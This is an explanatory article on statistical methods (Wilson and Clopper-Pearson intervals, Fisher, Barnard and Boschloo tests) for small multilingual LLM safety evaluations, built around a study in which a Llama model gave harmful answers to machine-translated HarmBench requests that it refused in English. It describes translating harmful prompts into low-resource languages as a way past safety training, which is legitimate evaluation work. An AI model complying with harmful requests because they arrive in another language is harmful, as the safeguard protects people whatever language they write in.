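# Statistical tests for small multilingual safety evaluations: pooled comparisons and per-language rates

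## What does a small multilingual safety evaluation measure?

A multilingual safety evaluation measures how often a large language model gives harmful answers to people who write to it in different languages. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for working malware, but mostly in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, describes safety training in other languages as rare and limited to a few languages with plenty of data. A model that refuses a request in English may therefore comply with the same request in Swahili. An evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests in each language and calculates the harmful-response rate, which is the share of those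 requests that get an answer labelled harmful.

An evaluation is small when it has only a few dozen requests per language. When each percentage in a table of results comes from 25 or 50 requests, chance alone can produce much of the apparent ranking of languages from safest to least safe.

### From a list of requests to a rate

The requests usually come from an existing English benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built one such benchmark, *HarmBench*, by summarising the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and then writing 510 "behaviours" that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. Of these, 400 are text-only. They include 200 standard behaviours, which are self-contained requests, and 100 contextual behaviours, which pair a request with a passage it refers to, such as a voter's profile with a request for an email persuading her that one party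 stuffed ballot boxes. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text.

The evaluator then translates the prompts, by machine or by hand. Work on *MultiJail*, an early multilingual data set, used both methods. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first put 15 English prompts through Google Translate into 30 languages. For the main study they expanded the list to 315 prompts, cut the number of languages to nine besides English, and hired native speakers to translate, with a second group of native speakers checking a sample. With either method, the evaluator normally translates the whole request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that this changes the language of every part of the prompt at once, so the evaluator cannot tell from a higher rate in Bengali whether translating the instruction or the harmful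 content made the difference.

The evaluator then runs the model and passes each answer to a judge, a person or model that labels it harmful or safe. Deng and colleagues used human judges for the 15-prompt pilot and then switched to GPT-4, citing the cost and subjectivity of human evaluation.

The lists are short mainly because each added prompt and each added language requires more human labour. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations in high-risk domains need native speakers of each language who also know the subject, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Even government projects lack enough people. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise that produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, but human reviewers worked from a single run per language, and some languages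 had few reviewers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), one graduate student per language checked the labels in English, Chinese and Hindi and agreed with the model judge on 78 to 85% of answers. For languages such as Igbo and Swahili, the study instead compared the labels with those on machine-translated answers.

Splitting the prompt list leaves even fewer prompts for each rate. An evaluator who reports standard and contextual requests separately has two rates per language instead of one. Each combination of language and prompt subset is a cell, with its own count and its own number of prompts.

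### Gaikwad's study

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) is a compact example with a fully published table. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, argues that safety benchmarks reflect the assumptions of the mostly English-speaking teams that write them and miss harms outside those assumptions. The experiment supports this argument with an inexpensive test that others can repeat.

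Gaikwad drew 100 of HarmBench's text behaviours at random, in proportion to the size of each subset: 50 standard, 25 contextual and 25 copyright. The machine translation model NLLB-200 1.3B translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from Meta. The judge was Llama-Guard-3-1B, which Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* describes as a safety classifier that generates "safe" or "unsafe" for each answer. The pipeline took about two hours on a consumer machine with an Apple M4 Pro chip.

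At that pace, running all 300 of HarmBench's standard and contextual behaviours in six languages would have taken roughly six hours (own calculation), so machine time did not require such a small sample. Gaikwad wanted a probe that a student could run on a laptop, and that choice leaves wide uncertainty on every figure.

The choice of languages matters for reading the results. Hindi is the only one of the five among the eight languages that *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a copy of the model's card, lists as supported. It is also the only one that Meta supports for the judge, so four of the five comparisons are in languages supported for neither the model nor the judge. Meta puts use of the model in unlisted languages out of scope, although the model's training data covered more than the eight.

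The other is the copyright subset, which Gaikwad dropped from the reported numbers. The model could reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so the subset measured ability more than safety. That is a good reason to exclude it, but Gaikwad presents it as something learned from the experiment, and the exclusion favours the headline result. The model complied in English, so including the subset would probably have raised the English score above zero. Without the subset, there are 75 prompts per language.

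Gaikwad's table gives percentages, from which the counts follow directly (4% of 50 prompts is 2 harmful answers).

| Language | Standard, of 50 | Contextual, of 25 | Total, of 75 | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.7% |

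The last column gives per-language rates, each computed over all the prompts in one language. A pooled comparison adds the counts of several languages before testing them against English. Here, the pooled languages had 35 harmful answers in 375 prompts (9.3%), and English had 0 in 75. Gaikwad reports that a one-sided Fisher exact test, a standard test for a difference between two proportions, rejects equal rates with p = 0.0013.

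Gaikwad concludes that the intervals around the individual cells are so wide that "no single percentage should carry weight", and that the pooled Fisher test is "the strongest defensible claim". Gaikwad also says, more loosely, that the qualitative result holds regardless: the model gave no harmful answers in English and some in every other language, most of them in the contextual subset. This correctly describes the 450 answers. Whether it also describes the model's behaviour on prompts that Gaikwad did not draw is a statistical question, and it is harder to answer for each of the other languages separately than for the five together.

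Gaikwad also compares the 9.3% with a 79% success rate that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and considers the gap consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison deserves little weight because the two studies tested different models from different developers.

The experiment measures how often one judge labelled one model's answers unsafe when the requests were machine translations of a list written in English. This is narrower than the argument around the experiment. Because the list stayed the same throughout, the counts can show whether the model refused known harms unevenly, but they cannot show harms that the list leaves out.

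### The vocabulary of chance

If Gaikwad had drawn a different 25 contextual behaviours, the counts would have been different even with the same model. This sampling variation is large with so few prompts. If the true rate of harmful answers in some language were 8%, about one set of 25 prompts in eight would produce no harmful answers, and about one in seven would produce four or more, an observed rate of at least 16% (own calculation). An evaluator who saw only one of those sets could report that the model is perfectly safe in that language or that it is rather unsafe.

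A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is an assumption about the true rates, usually that they do not differ. In the pooled comparison, the null hypothesis is that the model's true harmful-response rate is the same in English as in the other five languages taken together. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Gaikwad's p = 0.0013 means that, under those assumptions, zero harmful responses in English would occur about 13 times in 10,000.

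The p-value calculation assumes that the rates are equal, so 0.13% is not the probability that they are. Readers often mistake it for that probability. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

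Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. The assumption of equal rates may be false, but the p-value can also be small because the analyst chose what to present after seeing the results, so the dropped copyright subset matters when interpreting it.

A one-sided test counts departures in only one direction, here a lower rate in English, while a two-sided test counts departures in both directions and usually gives a larger p-value for the same data. Greenland and colleagues accept one-sided tests when the question itself has a direction, provided the analyst says when and why they are used. Gaikwad's argument gives a reason to expect a lower rate in English, but for the song lyrics, the English results might well have been worse.

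To estimate the size of a difference or rate, the evaluator needs a confidence interval, because a p-value does not indicate size. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Gaikwad's interval for the six harmful answers to 25 contextual prompts in Yoruba runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. This particular interval either contains the true rate or does not; the 95% is how often the method would succeed over repeated samples if its assumptions hold.

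Power is the probability, before data collection, that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If a model never gives a harmful answer in English but does so for 5% of requests in another language, a two-sided Fisher test with 75 separately drawn prompts in each language would reach p < 0.05 in only about 17% of evaluations. If the true rate in the other language were 10%, it would do so in about 77% (own calculation). A large p-value from an evaluation this small is therefore weak evidence that two languages are equally safe.

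All of this depends on whether the two groups of prompts are independent or paired. Samples are independent when the prompts in one group have no connection with those in the other, and paired when each prompt has a partner in the other group. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the difference with exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better. Gaikwad's prompts are paired across the six languages because each language received a translation of the same 75 requests, but Fisher's test treats the samples as independent.

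### Where the variation comes from

Wang separates two sources of noise in evaluation scores. Data noise comes from which questions the evaluator happened to draw. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each next word partly at random.

The two add up in a simple way. Let *q* be the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful answer, which differs from prompt to prompt, and let *p* be the average of *q* over all the prompts that the evaluator might have drawn. With one answer per prompt, the variance of a single yes/no result is

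*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)],

where the first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the average prediction noise. Consider two models with a rate of 10%. One always gives a harmful answer to a tenth of the prompts and never to the rest. The other gives a harmful answer to any prompt one time in ten. In both cases the variance is 0.09, so an ordinary interval for a proportion covers both sources together, as long as the evaluator drew the prompts at random and counts one answer for each.

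If the evaluator runs the same prompts again, the first model returns an identical count and the second returns a new one. Stable results on a rerun therefore show that prediction noise is low, but not what another 75 prompts would have shown. Some evaluators remove prediction noise by making the model always choose the most likely next word, as Mazeika and colleagues assume in HarmBench. Gaikwad's paper does not give this setting or the number of runs per prompt, though the denominators of 50 and 25 imply one counted answer per prompt. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose a single run per language after trial runs in English, Japanese and Chinese gave consistent totals.

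Translation and labelling errors are a third source. A mistranslation may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a judge that is weak in Yoruba may flag an innocent answer or pass a dangerous one. Such errors add noise if they are random, but if they lean in one direction, adding prompts only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Gaikwad suggests reading the numbers as a lower bound, because other researchers found that safety filters built around English do worse on prompts that are fully adapted to African languages. But a judge that flags too much would raise the count, and no Yoruba speaker has read the six answers behind the 24% in that cell.

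## How uncertain is a rate measured on 25 or 50 prompts?

Six harmful answers to 25 prompts give Yoruba an interval 32 points wide, even if the judge labelled every answer correctly. With 50 prompts, the interval is narrower but still wide. Gaikwad counted two harmful answers to the 50 standard requests in Hindi, which is compatible with true rates from about 1% to 13%. The exact limits depend on the formula the evaluator uses, and the one in most introductory textbooks is very inaccurate for counts this low.

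Below, *X* is the number of harmful answers, *n* is the number of prompts, *p̂* = *X*/*n* is the observed rate, and *p* is the unknown true rate.

### The textbook interval

The textbook formula, also known as the Wald interval, is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

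For 6 of 25, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 7.3% to 40.7%, which looks reasonable. For the English contextual requests, 0 of 25, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never gives a harmful answer. For 2 of 50, the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a rate cannot be negative. The lower limit is negative for every count of one, two or three out of 25, 50 or 75 prompts. Seven of the twelve cells in Gaikwad's table would have a zero-width interval or a negative limit (own calculation).

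Cutting the interval off at zero only hides the problem, because the formula still calculates the standard error from the observed rate. A sample that happens to contain too few harmful answers therefore also produces an interval that is too short.

Adding prompts does not always improve the textbook interval's coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the 95% textbook interval for many sample sizes and found that it changes erratically. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%. If the true rate is 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. These jumps occur because counts are whole numbers, so a tiny change in the rate or the sample size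 can mean that the interval for one particular count no longer contains the true rate. Textbooks often permit the formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five or ten. A true rate of 50% with 40 trials easily meets that condition, but coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the textbook interval.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It takes each candidate value of *p* in turn and computes the standard error from that candidate instead of from the observed rate. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within *z* = 1.96 of these standard errors:

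|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides, multiplying by *n* and collecting the powers of *p* gives

(*n* + *z*²)*p*² − (2*X* + *z*²)*p* + *X*²/*n* ≤ 0.

The limits are the two values of *p* at which the left side equals zero. The quadratic formula gives them as

*p* = [*X* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*X*(*n* − *X*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²).

For 0 of 25, the limits reduce to 0 and *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). Since *z*² is 3.84, the upper limit is 3.84/28.84, or 13.3%. For 6 of 25, the formula gives (7.921 ± 4.605)/28.84, or 11.5% to 43.4%.

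The centre of the second interval is 27.5%, higher than the observed 24%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, explain that the centre is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, very nearly the rate after adding two harmful and two safe answers to the data. The weight on 50% shrinks as *n* grows. For teaching, they suggest a shortcut of adding those four answers and then applying the textbook formula. For 0 of 25 the shortcut gives −2.3% to 16.1%, so it can still produce negative limits. Brown and colleagues recommend it only for more than 40 trials, and mainly because it is easy to remember. An evaluator with software has little reason to switch methods between cells of 25 and cells of 50, and can use Wilson for both.

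At an observed rate of 24%, the Wilson interval is 32 percentage points wide with 25 prompts, 23 with 50 and 17 with 100 (own calculation). Halving the width takes roughly four times as many prompts.

### Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. These are the probabilities of each possible count in *n* independent trials with the same rate. The lower limit is the rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain *X* or more harmful answers, and the upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% would contain *X* or fewer. For 6 harmful answers to 25 prompts, the limits are 9.4% and 45.1%. When *X* is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, which is 13.7% for 25 prompts.

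A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the data come in. The usual prior for a proportion is a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that control its shape. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after *X* harmful answers to *n* prompts is Beta(1 + *X*, 1 + *n* − *X*), and the 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Given the prior and the model of the data, the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability. Readers often mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

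Another common prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The Jeffreys limits below come from Brown and colleagues' tables, and I calculated the rest.

| 95% interval | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 0% to 0% | 7.3% to 40.7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 13.3% | 11.5% to 43.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 13.7% | 9.4% to 45.1% |
| Beta, flat prior | 0.1% to 13.2% | 11.6% to 43.6% |
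| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 9.5% | 10.7% to 42.9% |

Apart from the textbook interval, the methods give similar results for 6 of 25, and the Yoruba rate is imprecise under all of them. The Jeffreys interval stands out at zero, where its upper limit of 9.5% is too low. If the true rate were 10%, about 7% of samples of 25 would contain no harmful answer (own calculation), and the interval would miss the true rate in all of them. Brown and colleagues noticed this problem and proposed a modified version that uses the Clopper–Pearson limit when the count is zero. An evaluator who uses the Jeffreys prior on safety data needs that modification because zeros are common there. With the flat prior, the lower limit is slightly above zero even when the model gave no harmful answer.

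### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 data sets in total. They then computed every type of interval for each data set, at stated levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each type contained the true rate.

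Wilson intervals and Beta intervals with a flat prior stayed close to their stated coverage, even in the smallest data sets. Textbook intervals fell well short of theirs. Even with 100 questions, the 95% version contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the results, also fell well short. If all 25 answers are safe, every resample is too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than stated, but they were wider.

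These results agree with older calculations by Agresti and Coull, who also averaged over evenly spread true rates. They found that the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate 87.5% of the time with 30 trials and 90.1% with 50. The Wilson interval contains it 95.2% of the time at both sizes. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 97.3% of the time with 30 trials and 96.9% with 50.

The simulation's design favours the Bayesian interval, however, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. They also tried distributions that did not match the prior, and report that the Bayesian interval then generally did no worse than the textbook one, which is a much weaker reason to use it.

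A second difficulty matters more for safety evaluations. The average is taken over evenly spread true rates, only a tenth of which lie below 10%, whereas four of Gaikwad's five non-English standard cells are at 4% or less. Agresti and Coull report similar results for true rates centred on 10%, but those are also averages, so the next table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals at two fixed true rates (own calculation).

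| Method | True rate 2%, 25 prompts | True rate 2%, 50 prompts | True rate 8%, 25 prompts | True rate 8%, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 40% | 64% | 87% | 91% |
| Wilson | 91% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Beta, flat prior | 91% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 99% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

At a true rate of 2%, about 60% of samples of 25 contain no harmful answer, and for each of these the textbook interval has zero width and misses the true rate. The Wilson interval does far better but also falls short of 95% coverage. With 25 prompts, its coverage is lowest, at about 84%, when the true rate is just under 0.7%. The lower Wilson limit for a single harmful answer is 0.7%, so any sample with at least one harmful answer gives an interval that lies entirely above that true rate.

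This dip moves closer to zero in larger samples but does not disappear. It matters little in practice, because an interval from 0.7% to 19.5% is hardly misleading when the true rate is 0.69%, and the error overstates the danger. Agresti and Coull, and also Brown and colleagues, describe a correction that removes most of the dip by replacing the lower limit for a single harmful answer with 0.051/*n*, which is 0.2% for 25 prompts.

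### Guaranteed or average coverage

Clopper–Pearson is the only interval in the table guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The guarantee makes the interval wide because counts are whole numbers, so the method usually cannot set the chance of missing the true rate to exactly 2.5% on each side and has to keep it lower.

Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage justifies a wider interval. Agresti and Coull argue that most users take "95%" to describe a method's average coverage over many problems, not its worst case. On that reading, a "95%" interval that covers the true rate 98% or 99% of the time is also mislabelled. For most applications they prefer a shorter interval whose coverage is usually close to 95%, even if it is sometimes lower. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists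 on the guarantee.

Several statisticians objected in comments printed with the article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the stated level is a much smaller fault than coverage below it. They also pointed out that other exact methods, which need a computer search, keep coverage at or above 95% with shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson. In their reply, Brown and colleagues estimated that these intervals can still be 8 to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee within the model does not carry over to the real problem.

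That reply is persuasive for multilingual evaluations because the Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes a random draw of independent prompts and correct labels. If a judge misreads a tenth of the Yoruba answers, the difference between 94% and 97% coverage is a minor concern. Practitioners have nevertheless kept using the exact method. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes its use as abundant, despite criticism from methodologists.

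Wilson is the better default for a table that describes how uncertain each rate is, because a few points of coverage matter little there and the narrower interval is more informative. If a developer claims that the harmful-response rate is below some threshold, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit is preferable. Understating the upper limit could lead someone to release an unsafe model, and a method that errs only on the cautious side is easier to defend.

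### What a count of zero shows

The claim that a rate is below some limit comes up most often when the evaluator has seen no harmful answers at all. The relevant limit is then one-sided, because the rate cannot be lower than zero and only the upper end is in doubt. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent prompts all get safe answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

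(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p* this is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. This gives the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* prompts without a harmful answer. The rule gives 12% for 25 prompts (the exact one-sided limit is 11.3%), 6% for 50 (5.8%), and 4% for all 75 of Gaikwad's English prompts (3.9%). The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for 0 of 25 is higher, at 13.7%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end. An evaluator should choose between the one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the counts, and report the choice.

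Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of safe answers needed to show that the rate is below a given threshold. With no harmful answers, an evaluator needs 59 prompts to show a rate below 5% and 299 to show a rate below 1%. If one answer is harmful, the requirement for 1% rises to 473 prompts (own calculation). These numbers apply to each language separately, so showing a rate below 1% in each of six languages would require about 1,800 safe answers and no harmful ones. HarmBench's 300 standard and contextual behaviours would be just enough for one such claim per language.

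An observed 0% is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in that language. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time has a 28% chance of giving none on 25 prompts, so a 0% result is less than four times as likely from a model that never gives them. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of a 0% result is 78%, and the test barely distinguishes the model from a perfect one. In an evaluation of several languages, some zeros are likely to be luck. If the true rate were 8% in each of five languages and the evaluator drew 25 separate prompts for each, the chance that at least one language would show 0% would be about 49% (own calculation).

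Larger samples narrow the range, which matters because leading models now produce very few harmful answers on some benchmarks. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a mean safety score of 1.00, the maximum, on 670 English prompts. With no harmful answers, the upper limit on the harmful-answer rate would be about 0.4%. But the scores are rounded to two decimals, so if each answer counts as either 0 or 1, a score of 1.00 could mean up to three harmful answers. With three, the upper limit would be about 1.2% (own calculation). Readers need the number of harmful answers, not just the rounded score, to tell these cases apart.

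An evaluator also cannot assume that a model will be safest in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, tested several models on 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages. One of them, Olmo, gave harmful answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones, a pattern like the one Gaikwad found. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the one Gaikwad tested, gave harmful answers most often in English.

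Gaikwad's English rate of 0% over all 75 prompts has a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 4.9%. The intervals for Swahili and Bengali start above that range, at 5.5%, while those for Hindi and Yoruba (starting at 4.6%) and Tagalog (2.9%) overlap with it (own calculation). Deciding whether two rates differ requires a test of the difference rather than a check for overlap, because each interval describes only one language.

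## How does Fisher's exact test work, and when is another test better?

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the harmful answers between two groups at least as unevenly as the evaluator observed, if the true rate were the same in both. It starts from a two-by-two table of counts. For the pooled comparison in Gaikwad's data, the table is:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
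|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Other five languages | 35 | 340 | 375 |
| Total | 35 | 415 | 450 |

The row and column totals are called the margins. The statistician Ronald Fisher treated all of them as fixed, so his test covers only tables with 75 English prompts, 375 other prompts and 35 harmful answers. Only the number of harmful answers in English can vary.

### From the margins to a p-value

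Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of prompts in the two groups, *N* their sum, and *m* the total number of harmful answers. If the true rate is *p* in both groups, the probability of *x* harmful answers in the first group and *m* − *x* in the second is

C(*n*₁, *x*) C(*n*₂, *m* − *x*) *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵐ,

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* things from *n*. The unknown rate enters only through *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵐ, which is the same for every table with these margins. The probability of getting *m* harmful answers in total is C(*N*, *m*) *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵐ. Dividing the first expression by the second removes *p*:

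P(*x*) = C(*n*₁, *x*) C(*n*₂, *m* − *x*) / C(*N*, *m*).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and it explains why the test can be exact without anybody knowing the true rate.

For no harmful answers in English, the formula reduces to a product of 35 fractions:

375/450 × 374/449 × … × 341/416 = 0.00128.

The first fraction is the chance that one harmful answer, placed at random among the 450, lands outside English. The second is the chance that the next one also does, given that the first did, and so on. If the rates were equal, English would have 5.8 of the 35 harmful answers on average. No count can be lower than zero, so this table is the whole lower tail, and the one-sided p-value is 0.0013, as Gaikwad reports.

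The calculation ignores the pairing of the prompts across languages.

### One-sided or two-sided

A two-sided p-value also counts tables with surprisingly many harmful answers in English, and there are two common ways to calculate it. Irwin's rule adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. A table with 13 harmful answers in English has a probability of 0.0014, slightly more than the observed table, so it is excluded. Tables with 14 or more are included and add 0.0005, which brings the p-value to 0.0018. The other way is to double the one-sided p-value, which gives 0.0026 (own calculation).

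The two methods agree when the groups are equal in size but differ with 75 prompts against 375, so an evaluator should say which one the software used. Fay and Hunsberger (2017) review methods for comparing two proportions in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* and name Irwin's rule as the default in the statistical packages R and SAS.

Frank Yates, who worked on these tests with Fisher in the 1930s, preferred doubling the one-sided p-value. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, printed a 1946 letter in which Fisher justified doubling on the grounds that somebody who decides in advance to act on a probability below one in forty in either direction is using a total of one in twenty. Prescott (2019), in *Two-tailed significance tests for 2×2 contingency tables*, adds a practical argument, using a study of children with brain injuries.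 Of 47 children who were intubated before reaching hospital, 31 had a good outcome, compared with one of the six who were not. The one-sided p-value is 0.031, and so is the two-sided value under Irwin's rule, because no table in the other tail is improbable enough to count. A researcher using Irwin's rule could therefore declare a difference at the 5% level but could not say which group did better, because that would require a one-sided p-value below 2.5%. Doubling gives 0.061, which avoids the contradiction because the researcher would not declare a difference at all.

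MedCalc's *Fisher's Exact Test*, a page from a software maker's manual, gives two conditions for using a one-sided test. The analyst must have specified the direction before collecting the data, and must be prepared to treat a difference in the opposite direction exactly like no difference. The first condition protects the error rate, because an analyst who chooses the direction to match the counts and then tests at 5% will get a false positive up to 10% of the time.

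The second condition is harder to meet in a multilingual evaluation. A one-sided test suits a developer who has decided beforehand to pay for more Swahili safety training if the model does worse in Swahili than in English, and otherwise to do nothing. But a researcher who wants to know whether safety differs between languages would be unlikely to ignore a model that did worse in English, as some models do. Two-sided tests are therefore the sensible default for published comparisons. Even where a one-sided test is appropriate, ICH E9, the international guideline on clinical trial statistics that Prescott quotes, says it is preferable to halve the significance level to 2.5%, which removes the test's advantage.

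Gaikwad does not say whether the one-sided test was chosen before the data came in. The conclusion here is the same either way, since the p-values of 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0026 are all small.

### Why the test is conservative

The choice of test does matter in a smaller comparison. On the contextual requests alone, the model gave harmful answers to 0 of 25 in English and 5 of 25 in Hindi. If we treat the two languages as separate samples, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0502, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

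With 25 prompts in each of two languages and five harmful answers in total, there are six possible tables but only three possible two-sided p-values: 0.0502 when one language has all five, 0.349 when the split is four to one, and 1 when it is three to two (own calculation). The test therefore cannot reach p < 0.05 with five harmful answers. With six, it can only if all six are in one language, which gives p = 0.022.

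Because the p-value moves in steps like these, the test is conservative, meaning it produces fewer false positives than its stated level allows. If the true rate is 10% in both languages, a Fisher test at the 5% level rejects equal rates in only about 0.9% of evaluations with 25 prompts per language (own calculation).

Fixing both margins makes the steps between possible p-values larger. The evaluator fixes the number of prompts at 25 per language, but not the total number of harmful answers. Without that second restriction, there are 26 × 26 = 676 possible tables instead of six, and the p-value can take many more values. Experiments that fix both margins are rare. In Fisher's own example, a woman claimed she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea. He gave her eight cups and told her that four were of each kind, so both totals were fixed in advance.

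Fisher's test loses power as a result. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer in English but does so for 20% of requests in another language. With 25 prompts in each language, Fisher's test rejects only if there are at least six harmful answers, which happens in 38% of evaluations. A test that rejected at five would do so in 58% (own calculation). Because the possible p-values are discrete, adding subjects can also lower the power. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger with true rates of 1% and 80%, increasing each group from five to six subjects lowers the power of a one-sided Fisher test from 71.7% to 63.2%.

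### Mid-p, Barnard and Boschloo

The simplest remedy is the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed table and the full probability of the more extreme ones. For 0 of 25 against 5 of 25, the one-sided probability falls from 0.0251 to 0.0125, and the two-sided mid-p-value is 0.025. The false-positive rate is usually closer to the stated level than with Fisher's exact test, but it can sometimes exceed that level, which cannot happen with Fisher's test. With 25 prompts per language and a true rate of 10% in both languages, the mid-p false-positive rate is about 1.9%, still well below 5% (own calculation).

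Barnard's test keeps the guarantee and drops the restriction on the total instead. George Barnard proposed this approach in 1945. It works in three steps:

1. Rank all 676 tables by how strongly they suggest a difference, for example by the difference in rates divided by its standard error.
2. Assume a common true rate, and add up the probabilities of all tables ranked at least as high as the observed one.
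3. Repeat this for every common rate from 0 to 1, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

The third step is necessary because the true rate no longer cancels. With the ranking just described, the p-value for the example is about 0.021. Barnard's own later version, the CSM test, builds its ranking one table at a time, and Fay and Hunsberger warn that people use the name "Barnard's test" for both versions. An evaluator should therefore report the ranking used as well as the test's name.

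Boschloo's test follows the same three steps but ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. It can never give a larger p-value than Fisher's test. If the rates are equal, the chance that Fisher's p-value is 0.0502 or lower is at most 0.0502 for any given total. Averaged over all possible totals, the chance is still at most 0.0502, and it is usually lower because many totals have no possible p-value close to that limit. In the example, Boschloo's p-value is about 0.033.

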